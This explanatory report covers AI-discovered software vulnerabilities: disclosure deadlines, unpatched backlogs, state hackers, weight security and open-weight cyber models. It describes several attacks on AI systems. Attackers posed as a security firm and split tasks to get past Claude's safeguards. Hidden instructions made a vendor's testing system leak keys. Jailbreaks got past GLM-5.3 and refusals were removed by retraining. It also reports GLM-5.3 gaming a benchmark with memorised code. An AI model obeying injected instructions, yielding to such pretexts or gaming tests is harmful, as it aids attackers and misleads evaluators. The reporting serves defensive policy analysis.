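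The deadlines are flexible. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic negotiates a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It also tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

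OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. OpenAI usually publishes only if the maintainer agrees. It may publish without agreement if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also pass the report to government agencies without the maintainer's consent.

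OpenAI's approach is better for a volunteer who needs four months to fix a difficult flaw, but users have to trust OpenAI's judgment of what counts as diligent. Anthropic's deadlines let outsiders hold the company to a date, although it has missed some. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some flaws of high or critical severity were still overdue for publication and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

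Both policies apply to flaws that the companies find themselves. Approved users also find flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic at first restricted what Glasswing partners could reveal. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic relaxed these rules in May and said partners could share findings with other companies, government agencies, maintainers, journalists and the public.

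### A growing stock of unfixed flaws

If a program finds 20 flaws a day and maintainers fix 3, the list of known but unfixed flaws grows by 17 a day. The AI developer, the firms that check its findings and the maintainers may all hold parts of the list, often with instructions for reproducing each flaw. An attacker might have found the same flaws anyway, but one who steals the list doesn't have to search for them and so needs much less help from an AI model.

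The risk also grows with time, even if nobody steals anything. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of independently finding any given flaw on a list of 4,000. They would find about 40 in the first month. That percentage rises as their models improve, so a backlog that is tolerable now may become dangerous within months.

Publishing flaws that are still unfixed after the disclosure deadline reduces the number kept secret but reveals them to attackers. Keeping them secret protects users only until someone else finds them. Shorter deadlines therefore help if they make maintainers work faster or let users take other precautions, and do harm if maintainers are already working as fast as they can.

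Secrecy also makes a developer's claims hard to check. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work backward from the code to the flaw, but changing one word of the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered the text. The ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. It shows that Anthropic had written something specific about each finding, but readers can't judge whether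 a finding is real or serious until they see its description.

### When early access protects a system

The head start is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' access to its equal. It protects a system from attackers who search for the same flaw only if

time to find + time to verify + time to patch + time to install < head start.

In June, Anthropic predicted when rivals would match Mythos. If that prediction is right, Glasswing's first partners, who began in April, will have had a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months. The table applies the shorter figure, about 240 days, to three kinds of system.

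| Stage | Cloud service | Open-source library | Industrial controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Verify | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Patch | 14 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Install | 1 day | 30 days | 365 days |
| Total | 52 days | 88 days | 515 days |
| Result | 188 days to spare | 152 days to spare | 275 days too late |

Three of these durations are based on Anthropic's experience or policy. Most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. According to Anthropic's May update, high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The 30 days for installing a library's fix is the time Anthropic will allow between a patch and publishing the full technical details. The other figures, including all those for the controller after the first month, are illustrative.

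A cloud service benefits from a head start because its operator runs the software on its own servers, so installing a fix once protects every customer. A library's maintainers can't do this because thousands of other programs may include their code, and each program's developers have to adopt the new version and release it to their own users.

An industrial controller is a small computer that operates equipment such as valves or circuit breakers. Its owner may have to test a security fix on spare equipment and wait for a planned shutdown to install it, since a faulty update could cut off water or power. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Operators can reduce the danger before a patch arrives, for example by disconnecting the controller from the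 internet, but this doesn't remove the flaw.

The results depend heavily on the head start. If it were only 90 days, the library would finish with two days to spare. The two-week patching time is also optimistic, because it includes only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. By then they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and the slowest fixes were still to come. If a finding waited six months for someone to verify it, the library's total would rise to about 268 days, 28 days too late.

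Defenders who join late get a shorter head start. Few of Glasswing's first partners were power, water or healthcare organizations, and Anthropic added more of them in June. Many of the organizations that need the longest to install fixes therefore started about two months after the technology companies.

### How many flaws the programs found and fixed

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22, within weeks of the program's start. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's May update did not include the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

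The figure of 10,000 may overstate the number of serious flaws. When reviewers checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, they confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, as high or critical. At the same rate, about 6,200 of the partners' findings would keep their rating. The partners know their own code, though, and may have corrected many ratings before reporting them.

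The best figures for later stages come from Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which is separate from the partners' work. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 37,966 | Every distinct suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Findings that security researchers tried to reproduce |
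| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, including ones already known or unlikely to get a fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 sent directly |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which the project has released a fix |

The stages don't form a simple sequence, because the 3,225 direct reports skipped the outside review and may include false alarms. The last stage, installation, also has no count. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, so at most 629 of the known flaws have been fixed on every user's system.

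The backlog of unpatched flaws grew between May and November, even though the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to about 12%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, which left 1,499 unpatched. The backlog had reached 4,458 by November 2. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped sending reports.

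These rates are approximate. Anthropic may miss patches that projects release without announcing them, which would make the backlog look too large. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company removed many duplicates from November's total of reported flaws. Neither issue seems likely to explain a gap of seven to one.

OpenAI's public figures cover fewer stages. GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 unknown Firefox flaws and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, suggested fixes and tests that reproduce the flaws, and updates had begun to go out by early November. The 948 Linux exploits came from 1,724 flaws that the model had reproduced, and OpenAI reported 304 critical results, with proposed fixes, to the kernel's developers.

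### Why repairs fall behind

Verification is the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidate vulnerabilities at over 29,000 in early October. People had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months. By November 2 there were up to 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews, and about 28,000 findings had neither passed a review nor been sent to a maintainer. At the earlier rate of about 1,000 reviews a month, checking them would take more than two years. Anthropic reviews the most serious findings first, so the average wait matters less. But even if only half of the 28,000 were real, about 14,000 flaws would still be unreported.

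Anthropic's new OSS Scanner avoids this queue by sending findings straight to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to maintainers. In *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The projects that most need help may be the least able to use it. Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to these unreviewed reports, so a maintainer who falls behind won't see them published after 30 days.

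Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the second bottleneck. In May, several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers as under more stress than ever, with more proposed code changes, security reports and attacks on their projects. Many of the reports come from AI. A September issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that the capacity to sort reports now limits disclosure programs more than researchers' willingness to send them does.

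Repairs go faster when the people who find the flaws also own the code. They can assign staff to a repair without having to persuade a stranger that it is urgent. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much easier to fix than a flaw in an operating system, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

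Even a wealthy company that owns its code can struggle to fix flaws as fast as a model finds them. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes a Microsoft meeting in mid-May at which a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up with Mythos. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organizations. A volunteer project with far less money can hardly be expected to keep up.

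AI can write many patches, and some partners use Mythos for this. In June, OpenAI shifted Daybreak's focus from finding flaws to automating the whole patching process. But models remain less reliable at repair than at discovery. The Hacker News (2026) cites research in which capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 struggled to fix a flaw completely or avoid introducing new problems. A maintainer still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break other programs that rely on the old behavior.

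Six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This admission is somewhat more credible because the company had an interest in presenting its program as a success. Kitson (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities* that Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, warned later that month that a huge wave of software flaws could soon overwhelm existing security systems.

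### From a published fix to an attack

The head start does little to help defenders once a patch is released, when attackers can try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out what the flaw was. A model too weak to find an unknown flaw in millions of lines of code may be able to do this, because it only has to study the few lines that changed.

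Anthropic's 30-day wait before publishing technical details slows this only slightly for open-source software, because the patch is public. In the library example, maintainers release the fix on day 58, with 182 days of the head start left. But any machine without the update is at risk as soon as someone turns the patch into an exploit, which a model like Mythos can do in less than an hour.

Criminals have already carried out such attacks quickly without a restricted model. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on August 31, four days after the disclosure of two flaws in print-management software used by schools and offices. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which built a test laboratory, wrote exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The next morning they broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. The security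 firm GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so no developer could have cut off the attacker's account.

Seven weeks later, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, leaked before the patch was ready. Ezra and Zhang report that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out. Installing patches faster could not have protected websites during those 12 hours. Sharing a secret among many people risks leaks like this, and larger disclosure programs will probably have more of them.

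Automatic updates help most just after a patch is released, when attackers try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. A phone or browser that updates itself overnight is exposed for hours, while a school that waits for its technician's monthly visit may be exposed for weeks. Cloud operators can do even better by fixing their own code before attackers learn about the flaw.

### The call for a surge in defense

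On August 27, more than 100 companies and organizations signed an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in cyber defense. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and the security firm CrowdStrike (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They warned that "status quo security won't be enough" and that defenders had limited time before AI-enabled attacks became more widespread and complex.

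The signatories asked every organization to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and set higher standards for the technology it buys. They asked security companies to make AI-powered defenses accessible to infrastructure operators, and AI developers to provide access, funding and training. They asked governments to pay to protect essential services that lack staff or money. Many signatories sell the tools this work would require, but the unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard support their main point.

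Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, argues that governments have prioritized restricting models when they should have been helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves. It wants established government coordination bodies to provide operators with AI tools, services and guidance as soon as possible. This is a reason not to rely on vetted access alone, because a water utility with two technicians gains little from permission to use a model it has no time to run.

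In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers. It had already donated $4 million directly to open-source security organizations. Credits pay for running Claude, which can sort reports and draft patches, but they don't pay a maintainer's salary. If Anthropic had divided the $4 million equally among the 680 projects that had received its reports by November, each would have got less than $6,000.

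The fund also supports making projects resistant to whole classes of attack, which could matter more in the long run than faster patching. Most of the flaws publicly identified on Anthropic's dashboard by November were memory errors, like the overflow in the Linux file server. Programmers can prevent most such errors by rewriting the code in a memory-safe language, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the space it has reserved. The next generation of models would then find fewer flaws of this kind, and defenders would depend less on another head start. But rewriting old software is slow and can introduce other mistakes, so it won't clear the present backlog.

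Akrites is one of two new bodies meant to coordinate the repairs. About 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched it with the Linux Foundation on June 25, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). It gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to security incidents and a single disclosure procedure. When several finders report the same flaw, the shared team could check it once, which should save time as models increasingly find the same flaws.

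The US government set up the other body, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, under an executive order President Trump issued in June. Otto describes it as a channel for sharing information about AI cyber threats between the government and private companies, and Anthropic counts it among the coordinated efforts to fix vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse can reduce duplicate work and tell operators which flaws to repair first, but it doesn't add people who can write and install the fixes. If it gathers the details of unfixed flaws from many companies, it also becomes an unusually valuable target for spies and thieves.

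## State actors

Identity checks, classifiers and account bans make misuse harder, but an intelligence service can spend far more than a criminal to get around them. It can also wait for years, give its staff convincing false identities and protect them from prosecution at home. It has four ways to get the cyber abilities of a restricted model, and a vetted access program affects only some of them.

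| Route | What an access program can do | How far this helps against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Keep the permissive models for vetted users, monitor the rest, close accounts | Withholds the strongest help, but banned users come back with new accounts |
| Front company or recruited insider | Verify identities, cap the number of users, review traffic | Makes entry slow and risky, but a patient service could still get in |
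| Theft of the weights | Nothing, since only the developer's own security applies | No other safeguard works after a theft |
| A model built at home | Nothing | Defenders get only the time until that model is ready |

Few countries could build a frontier model. US experts estimate that China is perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). An access program can therefore delay China only briefly. North Korea probably can't train a frontier model, so keeping its hackers away from American models should achieve more, at least until they can download an equally good one.

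### State-linked accounts in the developers' threat reports

Developers publish reports on the malicious users they have caught. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Anthropic assessed that one group spied for Russia. Public reporting links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group had AI agents test its malware against security products and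 rewrite it until none detected it.

A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in the city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organizations and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Its AI agents searched for flaws around the clock and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't name a government behind it, and two of the operators were undergraduates.

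Neither group used Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either model, which is some evidence that its restrictions work. But both groups did serious damage with models that anyone can buy. According to Anthropic, none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, fake emails and unpatched machines, and they used AI to do work that would otherwise have required a large staff. Restricting the models that are best at finding flaws does little to prevent such attacks, because a model needs only general skills to write a convincing email or sort stolen files.

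Google and OpenAI have both reported hacking groups using AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. A group Google calls UNC2814 told Google's model Gemini to act as a security expert while looking for ways into routers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Russian-language groups had tried to refine malware and that alleged China-linked groups had prepared attacks on targets including Taiwan's semiconductor industry. At the time, these groups were mostly adding AI to tools they already had.

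Governments also use ordinary accounts for surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence office that, with an AI assistant, replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. Each step, such as summarizing a person's social media posts, could pass for ordinary research.

### How quickly developers find these accounts

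In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude to target about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. They told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims.

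Monitoring detected this state-backed operation only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The ten-day investigation was quick, but attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases completed some breaches in two or three hours. Closing the accounts didn't stop the method from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen similar automated attacks from every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

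The later cases are harder to date. Anthropic doesn't give the date the Changsha group first used Claude, but the group spent a month researching network equipment, so its accounts stayed active for at least several weeks. Detection also depends partly on luck and outside help. In one influence operation, a Russian actor supplied propaganda to a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic began its review after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group.

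All these reports leave out the groups that nobody caught. A careful group can divide its work among several companies so that none of them sees the whole attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) observed that malicious users increasingly appeared to combine several AI models. One China-linked group tracked by Google used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind a single connection. Another tried a script that opens a paid account, gets past the phone check and cancels the subscription, so losing one such account costs the group almost nothing.

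A vetted access program is better protected against disposable accounts than a public service. A script can't easily produce a matching face and passport, a hardware security key and a year of business records, so a state that wants a permissive model has to have a real person apply.

### Front companies and recruited insiders

Anthropic reports that some attackers already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, firms that evaluate models, and trusted access programs. The best-documented attempt was by Russian-speaking criminals, not a government. They hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system exposed its access keys for several companies' models. They then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. They tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

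An intelligence service would probably be more patient. It could register a company, wait out the year that Anthropic requires of small testing firms, and hire certified testers who might not know who they were really working for. It might not even need a new company, since an established firm can have excellent credentials and also work for a government. One of the Changsha students had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

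An even easier route for a state is to recruit or plant an employee at a firm that already has access. For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies under false names. In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that seemed to belong to such schemes and had used its models to prepare job applications. Some of the people involved may have been contractors who operated equipment inside the United States. A worker hired this way by an approved security firm would log in through the firm's own system with a valid key.

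Anthropic's background checks and limits on users make this harder, and the developer may notice if one tester suddenly runs hundreds of agents. A planted tester who adds a foreign ministry to a long list of legitimate targets is much harder to spot, because usually only the tester's employer can compare the list with its contracts.

Vetting still has some value against a state. To pass it, the state must use a person or company that took years to prepare, and it loses that work if the developer finds out. An intelligence service might accept this risk for a few important targets but not for a campaign against thousands, for which stealing the model would be much more useful.

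### Keeping the weights from a state

A thief who has the weights escapes the developer's checks and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The thief needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American think tank RAND, defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker each should stop. These levels are the standard way to describe how well model weights are protected.

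| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
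| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly call for good ordinary security, such as strict logins and prompt updates. At the higher levels, the developer must keep few copies of the weights, give very few people access to them, limit how much data can leave the machines that hold them, and prepare for spies among its staff. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any AI company and thought it would require help from national security agencies. The strictest measures also conflict with offering a hosted model commercially, because machines that answer requests from millions of people can't be fully cut off from the outside world.

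The developers have claimed less security than SL5. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not state hackers who single out the company, which is well short of SL4. The isolation and encryption that OpenAI uses for Astra address the right danger, but a list of controls is weak evidence that they would stop a determined state, and outsiders can't test them as they can test a classifier.

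Limiting outgoing data is one of the more promising defenses against weight theft because weights are very large files, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) argues that compression makes theft easier. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief can send out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft takes 100 days. If the thief can compress the file to a tenth of its size without ruining the model, it takes 10 days, and the developer has much less time to detect it.

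None of the developers' threat reports confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Google (2026) reported in February that it had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by well-resourced hacking groups, which governments usually sponsor, but had seen frequent attempts, mostly commercial, to copy models through their answers. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group called frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise", although the software that connects them to other systems was often vulnerable. Anthropic said the criminals who wanted its unreleased model never got into its own systems.

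This is mildly reassuring. But a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and copying leaves the original file in place, so the developer might never know. Protection against theft is also the clearest advantage of a compute limit over an access program, because the limit stops developers from training the models a state would want to steal.

### Intelligence agencies as admitted users

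Anthropic has given some states access to Mythos, so they don't need to steal it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American military networks and breaks into foreign ones. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview. One said the NSA was among the unnamed organizations to which Anthropic had given access. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access through the UK AI Security Institute.

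The NSA first used Claude Mythos on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June, the Financial Times reported that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and adapt the model. The Financial Times's sources didn't know whether these engineers assisted with live operations.

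By August, officials were saying that the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the US military's defenses and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A recently departed senior official said that ending this use would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Several news organizations, citing people with knowledge of the work, reported that the NSA has Mythos and is exploring how to use it in attacks. This evidence is fairly strong, but almost all of the sources were anonymous, and none confirmed that Mythos had been used in an actual break-in.

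The NSA also does defensive work. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). But CISA, the civilian agency that helps American companies and local governments defend themselves, got full access to Mythos Preview only around June 10, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The NSA had access at least seven weeks earlier, which is odd for a program meant to favor defenders.

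The White House can also change who has access. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But in August, the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA also has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing new models. If it tests them before release, it will learn what they can do before most defenders have them.

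### What this means for countries that might be targets

The Iranian and Chinese governments see the NSA, which has passed Anthropic's checks, as an attacker. Even America's allies have reason to worry, because foreign ministries, banks and phone companies around the world use much the same software.

Coordinated disclosure works only if whoever finds a flaw wants it fixed, and an intelligence agency may prefer to exploit it. If the NSA used Mythos to find an unknown flaw in a popular router, it could report the flaw to the manufacturer, which would protect everyone who installed the fix, or keep it secret and use it to spy. Keeping it secret would leave American hospitals that use the router exposed, as well as targets such as Iranian ministries. The US government has an internal process for making this choice, but other countries have no say in it and can't check the result.

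Anthropic would also find it hard to monitor such a user in the normal way. An intelligence agency's requests could reveal its targets, and no agency would willingly let a private company keep those requests for 30 days. The engineers working inside the NSA may know something about how it uses the model, but the agency can classify what they see.

Other governments can also make the argument about unilateral disarmament. If the United States has a model that might break into their networks, they have a stronger reason to steal it or build their own. The NonZero Newsletter also warns that a rival power could mistake a computer accident for the start of an attack and strike back. Some signs suggest this fear could also lead to an agreement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some Chinese officials have talked privately about arms control for AI, though nobody knows how it would work.

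### Stopping criminals but not major powers

An access program that stops most criminals but not China or Russia could still prevent most of the harm. Criminals attack constantly, choose victims such as schools and hospitals, and have little fear of retaliation. Major powers already employ skilled hackers, so a better model helps them less. They are also easier to deter from the most destructive attacks, because a government that blacks out another country's cities risks a war. Chinese hackers got into American water systems and power grids during the Biden administration but, as far as is publicly known, did not shut them down.

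The same break-ins also support the opposite view. Hackers who are already inside a power grid can wait for a war, and a government that is already fighting has less to lose. States are best placed to cause disasters on the scale that OpenAI calls severe harm. Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked. Anthropic's investigators found that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, since individuals with AI can now do what used to take a state. Fear of war has also never done much to prevent espionage, such as the theft of Ukrainian drone technology.

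States' hacking tools can also end up with criminals and other governments. In 2017, hackers published an exploit for Windows that the NSA had developed and kept secret. Within weeks, someone had built it into WannaCry, malware that spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

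How much of the harm an access program prevents depends mainly on how likely a rare, disastrous state attack is. As an illustration, suppose better models would let criminals carry out 1,000 more attacks a year, costing $10 million each, or $10 billion in total, and would also raise the yearly chance of a state attack costing $1 trillion. Suppose also that the program stops 80% of the added crime but has no effect on states.

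| Added yearly chance of the state attack | Expected cost of added crime | Expected cost of added state attacks | Share of the total that the program prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 billion | $1 billion | 73% |
| 1 percentage point | $10 billion | $10 billion | 40% |
| 5 percentage points | $10 billion | $50 billion | 13% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The program prevents $8 billion of expected damage in every row, which is a good reason to run it as a stopgap or alongside other measures. It can replace a compute limit only if something like the first row is true, or if defenders repair power grids and water systems before a state attacks them with a comparable model. The owners of those systems take the longest to install fixes.

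## Open-weight models of similar ability

A hacking group that can't train, steal or get approval to use a frontier model may still be able to download one. On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights for anyone to use. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

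### Why access controls stop at the download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine without an account, so the developer can't check their identity, monitor their requests or cut off their access, just as if they had stolen the weights. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, the developer can remove the files from its website but can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

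The only safeguards that come with a model's weights are its own refusals, which users can often easily undo with further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" once a dangerous model is public.

Many attackers won't need to retrain the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai's previous model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of 10 exploit-writing tasks that didn't mention a crime. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Unrestricted versions were already circulating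 online by then, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026).

Running these models requires server hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single rented server. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need several servers.

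### Equal scores on benchmarks

An open-weight model could match a restricted one in any of three senses: it could get the same benchmark scores, succeed as often in realistic attacks, or succeed as often for the same money. Benchmark scores are the easiest to compare. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, along with the patch for each. The model earns points for each step toward a complete exploit, from crashing the program to running its own commands. CAISI also uses a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag problems. Its July results show how far the open models then trailed:

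| Model | Exploit writing | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | No score | 32%, estimated from part of the test |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off the American companies' external filters for these tests, so the scores are closer to the performance a vetted user gets than to what the public gets. An attacker without approval may already find the best open model more useful than a stronger model that blocks their requests.

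Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it didn't manage to run its own commands on any of the 41 flaws tested, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap within weeks. It built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might gain from making open models look dangerous, but government testers have also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*).

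Scores can also overstate a model's ability. The security research firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training, which can reveal what the testers changed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between open and closed models, but it makes both look better at finding unknown flaws than they are.

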